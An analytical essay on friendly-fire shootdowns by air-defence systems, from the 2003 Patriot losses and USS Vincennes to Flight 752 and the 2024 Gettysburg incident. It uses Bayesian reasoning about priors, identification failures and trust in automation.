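According to the summary, one battery reported a missile and the command centre agreed. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. With each report the operators became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But a second report adds little if the same fault lies behind both, and the same interference or software flaw could have affected both batteries. The operators treated the agreement as confirmation without knowing whether this had happened.

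### Right 82% of the time, and wrong once in 20,500 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days of war, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. It described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies, though the ratio is closer to 4,600 to 1. It judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

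US batteries engaged 11 targets in all, so nine of 11 engagements, or 82%, were correct. Hawley calls the remaining 18% an unacceptable rate of fratricide. The same record seems far better when measured against friendly flights, with one aircraft lost per 20,500 sorties. Bayes' rule connects the two rates. If the batteries fired on every real missile and on one in 20,500 friendly sorties, the likelihood ratio of an engagement was 20,500. Multiplying it by prior odds of about 1 to 4,600 that a target was a missile gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%, that an engaged target was a missile.

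Neither number alone describes how safe Patriot was. The 82% depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With the same two friendly losses, the figure would have been 98% if Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas, and 33% if it had fired one.

The figure of one in 20,500 includes flights that never came near a Patriot battery. It leaves out the F-16 and the pilots who, according to the history quoted in Trench Art, manoeuvred hard and called for help to break a Patriot's lock. It also rests on only two losses, which are compatible with a long-run rate between about one in 5,700 and one in 170,000.

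Neither number covers the missiles that Patriot did not engage. The Army history lists at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that, of the 14 that no battery engaged, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the other nine, though at least three may have been heading somewhere harmless. Patriots shot down none of the cruise missiles.

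The Defense Science Board also pointed out that there were many chances for error. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and if each had observed every sortie, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, two or three fratricides would be expected. The real number of observations was surely smaller, since no battery could have observed every sortie. The board called for extra safeguards, such as reserved corridors for returning aircraft.

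The record also differs by type of alarm. Nine of ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only supposed anti-radiation missile engaged was the Tornado.

### A prior for the whole world's missiles

Iraq probably fired no anti-radiation missiles. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reports that Central Command's list of munitions launched by Iraq consists of two types of ballistic missile, FROG rockets and one cruise missile. Forces normally launch anti-radiation missiles from aircraft, and Iraq's jets never counterattacked. The only anti-radiation missile in any of these accounts is the one the F-16 fired, although the list does not prove that Iraq fired none.

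On the night the Tornado was shot down, the Patriot crew could not have known that Iraq's aircraft would stay away for the rest of the war. But the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered far more than Iraq's weapons. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, they were very broad because they reflected the many such missiles available worldwide. An ordinary descent towards an air base was enough to meet them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that they were "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet" them.

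A fixed rule like this can have the same effect as a prior, even if it contains no number for how common a threat is. Suppose there are 20 types of anti-radiation missile in the world, and friendly aircraft match the flight profile of each on one flight in 1,000. If the profiles do not overlap, a rule that covers all 20 types will wrongly match one friendly flight in 50. If the enemy owns only two of the types, a rule for those two will wrongly match one friendly flight in 500 and still catch everything the enemy can fire. Including the other 18 types makes sense only if there is a real chance of meeting them. The risk of the narrower rule is that it would miss a missile nobody knew the enemy had.

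The crews' training had the same bias. It covered generic threats but not Iraq's particular weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. Crews also knew little about the assumptions in their own equipment. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, lists as a problem the minimal knowledge of the data loaded into Patriot at start-up, where the data came from and how they affected the air battle. A crew that does not know the system's prior cannot correct for it when it is too high.

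### What does a silent transponder prove?

The Tornado's failure to answer the battery's identification signal seemed to confirm that it was a missile. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to answer. Since a missile never answers, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 divided by the share of friendly aircraft that don't answer.

The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Government Executive, an Army briefing also described electronic identification as unreliable. Neither source gave a failure rate, so the table uses several assumed rates. The prior odds are the war's ratio of one ballistic missile to about 4,600 friendly sorties. The correct prior for anti-radiation missiles was even lower.

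| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent track is a missile | Further likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 18% | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2% | 46 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.2% | 460 |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | 0.07% | 1,500 |

A missing IFF reply and a mildly suspicious flight path together make a reasonable case for firing if IFF almost never fails. But if it fails one time in ten, nearly all the evidence has to come from the flight path, and meeting criteria that a routine descent can also meet is not strong evidence. A crew defending its own lives might be justified in firing even when the target is more likely friendly than hostile. At that failure rate, though, failing to fire on a real threat would have to be several hundred times as bad as firing on a friendly aircraft to justify firing on the missing reply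 alone.

Repeating the query doesn't help much either. A transponder without power won't answer any query, so ten unanswered queries provide little more evidence than one. A Mode 1 query might have provided more information, and the British board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. However, a complete loss of power could have prevented replies in both modes.

Heavy traffic can also make a missing transponder reply weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. According to the Army briefing, so many systems queried aircraft in earlier tests and exercises that the transponders became overloaded. A big air campaign puts more friendly aircraft in the sky and more radars on the ground to query them. More of the friendly aircraft may then fail to reply when crews are most inclined to treat a missing reply as hostile.

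### How much did the wrong prior matter?

The British board named eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss and did not rank them. A change in any one of several might have prevented the loss, and the board was firm that a Mode 4 reply would have. It thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a wider picture of the airspace, and that the Tornado might have taken another route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The accident needed most of these things to go wrong together, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense.

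Central Command emphasised the failed IFF, which explains why this aircraft was shot down and its partner, flying just ahead, was not. But IFF was known to be unreliable, and across 41,000 sorties some returning aircraft were bound not to respond. The broad criteria and the training explain why a missing response and a descent were enough for a battery to shoot one down. The wrong prior was a major cause here, in combination with heavy friendly traffic, another of the routes to misclassification described earlier.

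The F/A-18 case is different. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, so crews were right to expect them. A lower prior might have made the battalion's officers more sceptical of the reports, but the more direct causes were misleading evidence that looked reliable and an order that did more than its author intended. In the Tornado case, the crew had too little contact with other units, whereas the batteries near Karbala were in contact and passed an error to one another. Better links help only if they bring in information without the same fault.

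Automation also played a larger part in the loss of the F/A-18. According to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado made the launch decision themselves, although they did little to question the display. But both losses fit the Defense Science Board's broader criticism that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks, in which a large share of tracks would be hostile. The crews were using those procedures in Iraq, where almost no tracks were hostile.

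### Trust, and the price of caution

Hawley mainly blames misplaced trust in the system. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army grew complacent and reduced its crews' experience and training. It taught them, in a phrase Hawley quotes, to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question", which in effect meant assuming that its alarms had a precision of 100%.

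The Army had reason to expect that Patriot would misidentify friendly aircraft. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. According to Boese, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and there were more simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002. The U.S. Army acknowledged in an information paper that, during the war, Patriot sites in different countries did not tell each other about the anomalies they were seeing. Hawley had warned about reliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

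The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley agrees that the crews needed to be able to question the machine, but doubts that putting a person in charge of it achieves much by itself. People are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice, whatever mode is selected. The Army later changed its software and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reports that fratricides were still far too frequent in a 2006 test of the new software.

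Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode either. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on checking each one will be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through. In that situation, trusting the system too little is as dangerous as trusting it too much was in 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, a battery had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage even a single short-range FROG-7.

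After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews facing a ballistic missile often had no time to ask for permission, so the restriction, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". The effect was like setting a detector's threshold so high that it never raises an alarm.

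The value of the ban depended on how many more missiles Iraq would fire. Batteries had so far engaged 4.5 missiles for every friendly aircraft they destroyed. If that ratio had continued, the ban would have been worthwhile only if a missile getting through did less than about a quarter of the harm of losing an aircraft. A narrower ban on shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles would have sacrificed very little protection, but it would not have saved the F/A-18. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the full ban did no harm. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

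## Why did USS Vincennes take an airliner for a fighter?

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew thought the plane was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. But Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, had recorded it climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code.

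In the Patriot shootdowns, computers supplied the wrong label, but on Vincennes the crew misidentified the airliner while using an automated system that tracked it correctly. The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own reviews.

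### Seven minutes

At 10:13 Iranian time, Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats after its helicopter reported taking fire from one group of them. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The table compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports and actions, with distances in nautical miles. Only military aircraft send Mode II identification codes, while both military and civilian aircraft send Mode III codes.

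| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, Mode III code | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy"; several thought they heard a report of an F-14 |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator read a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
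| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05 |

The missiles hit at 10:24:43, when the airliner was eight miles away at 13,500 feet and flying at 383 knots. That evening the crew reported in writing that it had been at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending. Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's version and also put the aircraft outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

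Some of the crew's reports were true. The aircraft was coming towards the ship and gaining speed, as a climbing airliner does. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

Rogers first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim another gun threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked and engaged targets.

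### Where the F-14 came from

Aegis could report an aircraft's position, its movement and the codes it sent, but could not identify its type. The ship's radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment".

The Mode II code came from a separate indicator on the operator's console. According to Fogarty's report, the operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and for almost 90 seconds the indicator kept querying the area around the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Nobody confirmed which aircraft had sent the code, but the main Aegis system, which matches codes to tracks, never recorded Mode II for Flight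 655. The operator had probably attributed a real code from another aircraft to the airliner.

Another crew member then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens in front of Rogers. That label was much easier to see than the altitude, which was evidence against it, because the screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but operators had to read its altitude as a number on their own consoles.

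Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if its data had been his only source. The design of the displays contributed to the mistakes, although Time summed up the leaked findings with the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the code indicator follow the selected track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and to test operators psychologically.

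### Why the crew expected an attack

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. The attack killed 37 American sailors, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an archive of diplomats' recollections. Stark's crew had failed to stop a real threat, so the US military revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. The United States also warned airlines that aircraft that failed to identify themselves might be at risk.

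The attack on Stark was a good reason to reconsider the threshold for firing, because it showed how much harm a missed threat could do. It was much weaker evidence about the prior probability of an Iranian attack, since the aircraft was Iraqi and its pilot had made a mistake. A captain who both lowers the threshold and raises the prior because of the attack will fire on much weaker evidence than either change alone would justify.

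The crew had better reasons to expect Iranian aircraft. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. On 2 July another American cruiser, USS Halsey, had warned one away. Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle with US forces on 18 April, so an aircraft leaving it during another gun battle was a legitimate cause for concern. An Iranian patrol plane was also in the air to the west and could have guided an attacker.

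Commanders had also warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. But Crowe wrote that Muslim and American holidays "inevitably" produced such reports. If warnings come before every holiday, one more is little evidence that an attack is coming.

The crew's procedures also led them to expect an enemy. Under task force guidance, ships were to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", whether airliner or fighter. Crist later ordered a correction. The ship's training had included many simulated attacks by missiles, aircraft and small boats, and a crew trained mainly on attacks may come to expect them too often, like a program trained on too many threats. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include drones flying like airliners near the simulated enemy.

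### How common were airliners, fighters and attacks?

Civilian flights were common in the area. Fogarty's report lists 10 civilian departures from Bandar Abbas for that Sunday, but they share six flight numbers, so there may have been only six aircraft. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July, or about 250 a day. Air routes covered at least half the navigable waters of the Gulf.

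Fighters were also common at Bandar Abbas. Besides the daily F-14 patrol, Iran had flown 25 two-plane fighter patrols in the first half of June. If each patrol is counted as one departure, fighters made up perhaps a quarter to a third of departures from the airfield. Before seeing any other evidence, the crew could reasonably have thought an F-14 quite possible.

An attack was far less likely. Iran had rarely used fighters against ships since August 1986, and its air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been on 2 February, five months earlier. In the month to 2 July, American ships challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times, and the report mentions no attack by any of them. If more than about 2.4% of such aircraft had been attackers, the chance of 125 challenges without an attack would have been less than 5%. A gun battle raises the probability of an attack, but even correctly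 identifying an F-14 would not have shown that it was attacking.

The record of challenges could mislead a crew about the mix of aircraft in the sky, because ships chose which aircraft to challenge. Of the 150 challenges in that month, 83% were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, while hundreds of other airliners flew past unchallenged.

### How much did the false evidence matter?

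The next calculation uses invented likelihood ratios for illustration. It compares only two possibilities, an attacking fighter and an airliner, and a ratio below 1 favours the airliner.

| Evidence | As Aegis recorded it | As the crew reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Approached off the corridor's centre line without answering | 5 | 5 |
| Identification code | Mode III only: 0.2 | Mode II as well: 20 |
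| Altitude | Climbing: 0.1 | Descending: 20 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 2,000 |

The first ratio is low because airliners often behaved the same way. The aircraft was inside a 20-mile-wide corridor, between three and four miles from its centre. Its failure to answer warnings was also weak evidence, much like the Tornado's missing transponder reply in 2003. A briefing for newly arrived ships said of the military distress frequency that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency either, because he was busy with take-off and two air traffic control centres. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

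The next table shows the resulting probability of an attack. A prior of 1 in 1,000 might suit a quiet day, and a prior of 1 in 10 might suit a day with a gun battle in progress.

| Prior | Evidence as recorded | Only the Mode II reading false | Only the descent false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 53% | 69% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 9% | 91% | 95% | 99.95% |

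Replacing the recorded code with the false one multiplies the odds that the aircraft was a fighter by 100, and replacing the climb with a descent multiplies them by 200, for a combined factor of 20,000. Expecting an attack, which moves the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, multiplies the odds by only about 111. On these numbers, the two errors together contributed far more to the misidentification than the expectation of an attack did.

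If failing to stop an attack is 10 times as bad as destroying an airliner, a captain should fire when the probability of an attack exceeds about 9%. With a prior of 1 in 10, the evidence as recorded puts the probability well below that threshold, but either false report alone raises it above. If the captain initially thought an attack was as likely as not, the probability would be close to the threshold even with accurate evidence.

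The multiplication assumes that the code and the descent were independent evidence. If operators reported a descent because they already believed the aircraft was an F-14, that report should have carried no weight. With a prior of 1 in 10, the Mode II reading and no altitude information, the probability that it was an F-14 would be 92%. Checking the altitude would have lowered that to 53%, and checking the code as well would have lowered it to 1%.

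### Did the operators see what they expected?

Fogarty could not reconcile the reported descent with the tapes. The main reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the officers in charge. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to study the crew, and drew on their advice in suggesting *scenario fulfillment*. In this explanation, the coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 after the Mode II reading, then unconsciously distorted information to fit that belief. This resembles the threat priming studied in laboratory experiments, except that much of the priming came from one early piece of evidence.

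The coordinator broke in on the ship's internal circuit at every pause to report a descent, and was reportedly yelling by the end. According to Crist's review, the coordinator's own console would have shown a steady climb. The senior air-warfare officer, whom Rogers trusted most on such matters, passed on the reports without checking the altitude on the console directly in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

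Simpler mistakes could also explain the reports. Fogarty thought it entirely possible that the coordinator had read out only distances, which others took for altitudes, or had swapped the distance and altitude on the display. Listeners who heard distances of 12, 11 and 10 miles as altitudes could easily think the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet.

Some of the errors may be errors of memory. Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty thought one of them was recalling the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. There was no recording of the internal circuit to check what people had said at the time.

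Rogers had another explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructs it from interviews. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had numbered the same aircraft 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number without alerting anyone. Another ship then happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number and read out the A-6's details, including a descent.

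The tapes support part of this account. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but only on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't refute the A-6 explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474.

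The timing is harder to explain. According to Fogarty's timeline, track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, no later than about 10:23:45. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes Rogers received had been correct until then. The A-6 could have started the belief that the airliner was descending, but it could not have supplied new readings for the coordinator's later reports.

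Dotterway compared the tapes with 18 of the crew's recollections and concluded that the crew had failed to distinguish between two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. The errors in altitude tended to grow as the airliner approached, but this could equally be because the operators were becoming more convinced that it was a fighter. Dotterway's thesis includes only one altitude from the tapes for the A-6, so the data cannot show whether it descended.

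*The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) later treated the track numbers as one possible explanation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, states it as fact, which is more than the evidence supports. Both explanations could be true, since a wrong track number could have suggested a descent, and operators who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 would have had little reason to doubt it.

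### The same aircraft, seen from USS Sides

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, had heard Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14 but judged it no threat. Fogarty's report gives four reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to Sides, F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, Sides had detected no fighter radar, and earlier flights had set a precedent. The second reason would have applied even if the aircraft had been an F-14.

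Sides had also aimed its missile-control radar at the aircraft, according to Cox. A fighter pilot would probably have noticed and reacted, but this aircraft flew on. Some of Carlson's crew recognised it as a commercial flight. Carlson later explained that it had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*.

Carlson's judgement shows that a captain who had heard the F-14 report could still reach the right answer, but Rogers can't fairly be judged by it. The crew of Sides had no false Mode II reading, and their ship was not in the gun battle or the one the aircraft was flying towards. Carlson assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information, so he did not pass on the one judgement that might have corrected the Vincennes crew's mistake.

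### Was it reasonable to fire?

Crowe thought Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course", given what the captain believed. An aircraft from a military airfield was approaching during a battle and ignoring warnings, and it would soon be close enough to fire. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, and he had less than a minute left once the aircraft came within about 10 miles. Crowe believed that a captain must rely on the crew at such a moment, and that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

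Crowe also argued that the false reports had probably not changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he reasoned, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". An attacker might use a civilian code and an air corridor as a disguise, and it could have attacked even at 13,000 feet. Crist disagreed about the altitude, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

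Crowe's argument in effect gives the civilian code and the climb likelihood ratios close to 1. With a prior of 1 in 10, the illustrative calculation would then give a 36% probability of an attack, which is enough to justify firing if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. But the same reasoning would have justified firing at almost any silent airliner on that route during the battle. This defense of Rogers depends on accepting that an airliner could do little to prove itself harmless. Fogarty proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, where ships would be unlikely to mistake them for attackers.

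Fogarty found no negligence, and the Navy gave Rogers a medal at the end of his tour. A memorandum in another release of the US Department of Defense report records that Crist had censured one officer, but Carlucci had the censure withdrawn.

Later criticism focuses on why Vincennes was in a battle at all. Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role and had taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station that morning, until a superior ordered it back. When the helicopter reported gunfire, which Cox thinks was probably a warning, Rogers reversed course at full speed and entered Iranian waters against standing orders. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, and they did allow ships to pursue an attacker that was still an imminent threat. But the commander who approved the attack on the gunboats did not know that Vincennes was in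 Iranian waters. Crowe told the press that the ship had not been there, but later admitted that it had.

Other captains in the area thought that Rogers's aggression had created the emergency. Film shot aboard the ship shows shouting, cheering and confusion among the crew, according to Cox. If the critics are right, the decision to fire may have been defensible on the information Rogers had, but he was partly responsible for the conditions that made that information so poor. The battle gave the crew their best reason to expect an attack and left Rogers almost no time to check whether one was happening.

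## Have later air defences made the same mistake?

Later air defences have made the same mistake several times. In January 2020 an Iranian battery shot down an airliner leaving Tehran. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, and in March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. The first two cases have the fullest public accounts. In both, the people who fired had good reason to expect an attack and lacked, or ignored, information that would have shown the target to be harmless. Both cases therefore resemble the loss of Iran Air 655 more than the loss of the Tornado in 2003, in which an overly broad definition of a threat was a major cause.

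### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at US soldiers in Iraq, in retaliation for the American drone strike that killed the Iranian commander Qassem Suleimani. Iranian troops were bracing for a counter-strike, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*, but none came. Hours after the Iranian attack, a Tor-M1 short-range air-defence system fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard.

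Iran blamed a setup error. Its investigators said the battery's crew had misaligned the radar by more than 100 degrees, so the display showed aircraft in the wrong direction. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the airliner was in an approved civilian corridor and sending identification codes, but an operator manually classified it as a cruise missile.

If Iran's account is right, the misalignment added false evidence and also changed the prior that seemed to apply. Almost every aircraft climbing away from a working civilian airport is an airliner, so an operator who sees one there should start with a very low prior for a threat. The misalignment made Flight 752 appear on a part of the display where a cruise missile was more plausible. Suppose that 1 track in 10,000 near the runway would be a missile that night, and 1 in 10 on the side from which the crew expected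 an attack. Putting the airliner on the wrong side would then multiply the odds of a missile by about 1,100, even if the crew's priors for both places were correct.

A call to the command centre could have exposed the error. According to Iran's preliminary findings, the centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight for take-off four minutes earlier (Janes, 2020), so its staff might have realised that the battery's radar was misaligned. But the battery's message never reached the centre, and Iran did not explain why. Although the crew had a standing order not to fire without permission, it fired after getting no answer.

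Most of this relies on statements from Iran, whose forces shot down the airliner. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the misalignment plausible but notes that Iran provided no evidence for it. A Canadian government team reached a similar view in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, after missile experts told the team that an operator could conceivably misalign the system by 105 degrees. The team's report concludes that the operator "likely misidentified" the airliner, but it does not accept that the operator's actions were the only cause, because Iran disclosed so little about its training, procedures and chain of command.

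The Cove suggests that the Tor might have recognised a friendly aircraft if the crew had left it in automatic mode. That is speculation, and a computer using a misaligned radar would also have had the wrong direction. Closing the airspace would have been a surer protection, because a crew that expected only missiles would have had no airliner to mistake for one.

### What the crew of the Gettysburg believed

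The Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships, which was fighting the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. On the evening of 21 December 2024 the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

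Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, reconstructs the timeline from the Navy's investigation. By 21:51 Universal Time, all the strike aircraft had landed on the carrier, but two fighter patrols, some refuelling jets and a radar plane were still in the air. At 23:23 the Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, which were F/A-18s returning to land. The first was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and the second was five nautical miles behind. The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at the first within about two minutes, then at the second. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

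The crew of the Gettysburg was right to expect missiles, but its worse mistake was about friendly aircraft. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, citing the investigation, reports that observers on the ship believed all of these aircraft had landed. Investigators also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the ship's identification systems were working.

An invented example shows how much these two beliefs could matter. Suppose the crew should expect an average of 0.1 missile tracks and two friendly ones over the next few minutes, which makes the prior odds of a missile 1 to 20. If the crew's estimate for missiles stays the same but it is 99% sure that every jet has landed, it expects only 0.02 friendly tracks, and the odds become 5 to 1.

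The second belief affects what a missing IFF reply means. If operators think that 1 friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If the ship's own IFF is broken, no aircraft's reply gets through, so a missing reply doesn't change the odds. The table gives the probability that a track with no IFF reply is a missile.

| | Crew knows IFF is out of order | Crew thinks IFF is working |
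|---|---|---|
| Crew knows jets are still flying | 5% | 83% |
| Crew thinks all jets have landed | 83% | 99.8% |

The fault in the 2003 Tornado case was probably in the aircraft's transponder, so it affected only that aircraft. A fault aboard the ship can make every friendly aircraft look hostile at once. A second silent track then seems to confirm that an attack is under way, even though both tracks are silent because of the same fault.

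### Seven ways to recognise a friendly jet

The crew had several other sources of information. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation at length. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same kind, adds details in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His details deserve more caution because he wrote before the Navy released its findings and named no sources.

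| Source of information | What went wrong | Account |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Failed about 11 times a day in the week before, and five times in the last five hours | Shukla |
| Link 16, a network on which aircraft report their identity and position | Down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 | Seck |
| A second network that combines the ships' radar data | Down that night | Eyer |
| The ship's own radar | Crew reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land | TWZ |
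| The radar plane overhead | Had radar problems | TWZ |
| The flight plan | Crew had a few printed slides, which left out the fighter patrols | Shukla |
| Voice radio | Someone on the carrier said the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough | Eyer |

Several of these failures had common causes, which made a mistake far more likely than if each source had failed independently. The first three sources all fed the ship's combat system, Aegis, and a Navy official told reporters that an Aegis software problem affecting IFF existed across the fleet. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, which left little chance to find out which links worked.

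People on the Gettysburg decided to fire, but they relied on an automated safeguard. According to Eyer, the missile system queries a target's IFF before every launch and will not fire if it gets the right reply. Eyer writes that faulty software on the Gettysburg sometimes delayed replies, and that the system fires if the reply never arrives. One operator had received a correct reply from the jet earlier. The crew then cut the radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a missile.

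### Was the captain to blame?

In 1988 Admiral Crowe thought the captain of the Vincennes had acted reasonably on the information he had. The Navy was much harsher on the captain of the Gettysburg. Its investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They found that the captain had little grasp of the situation and that the crew could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

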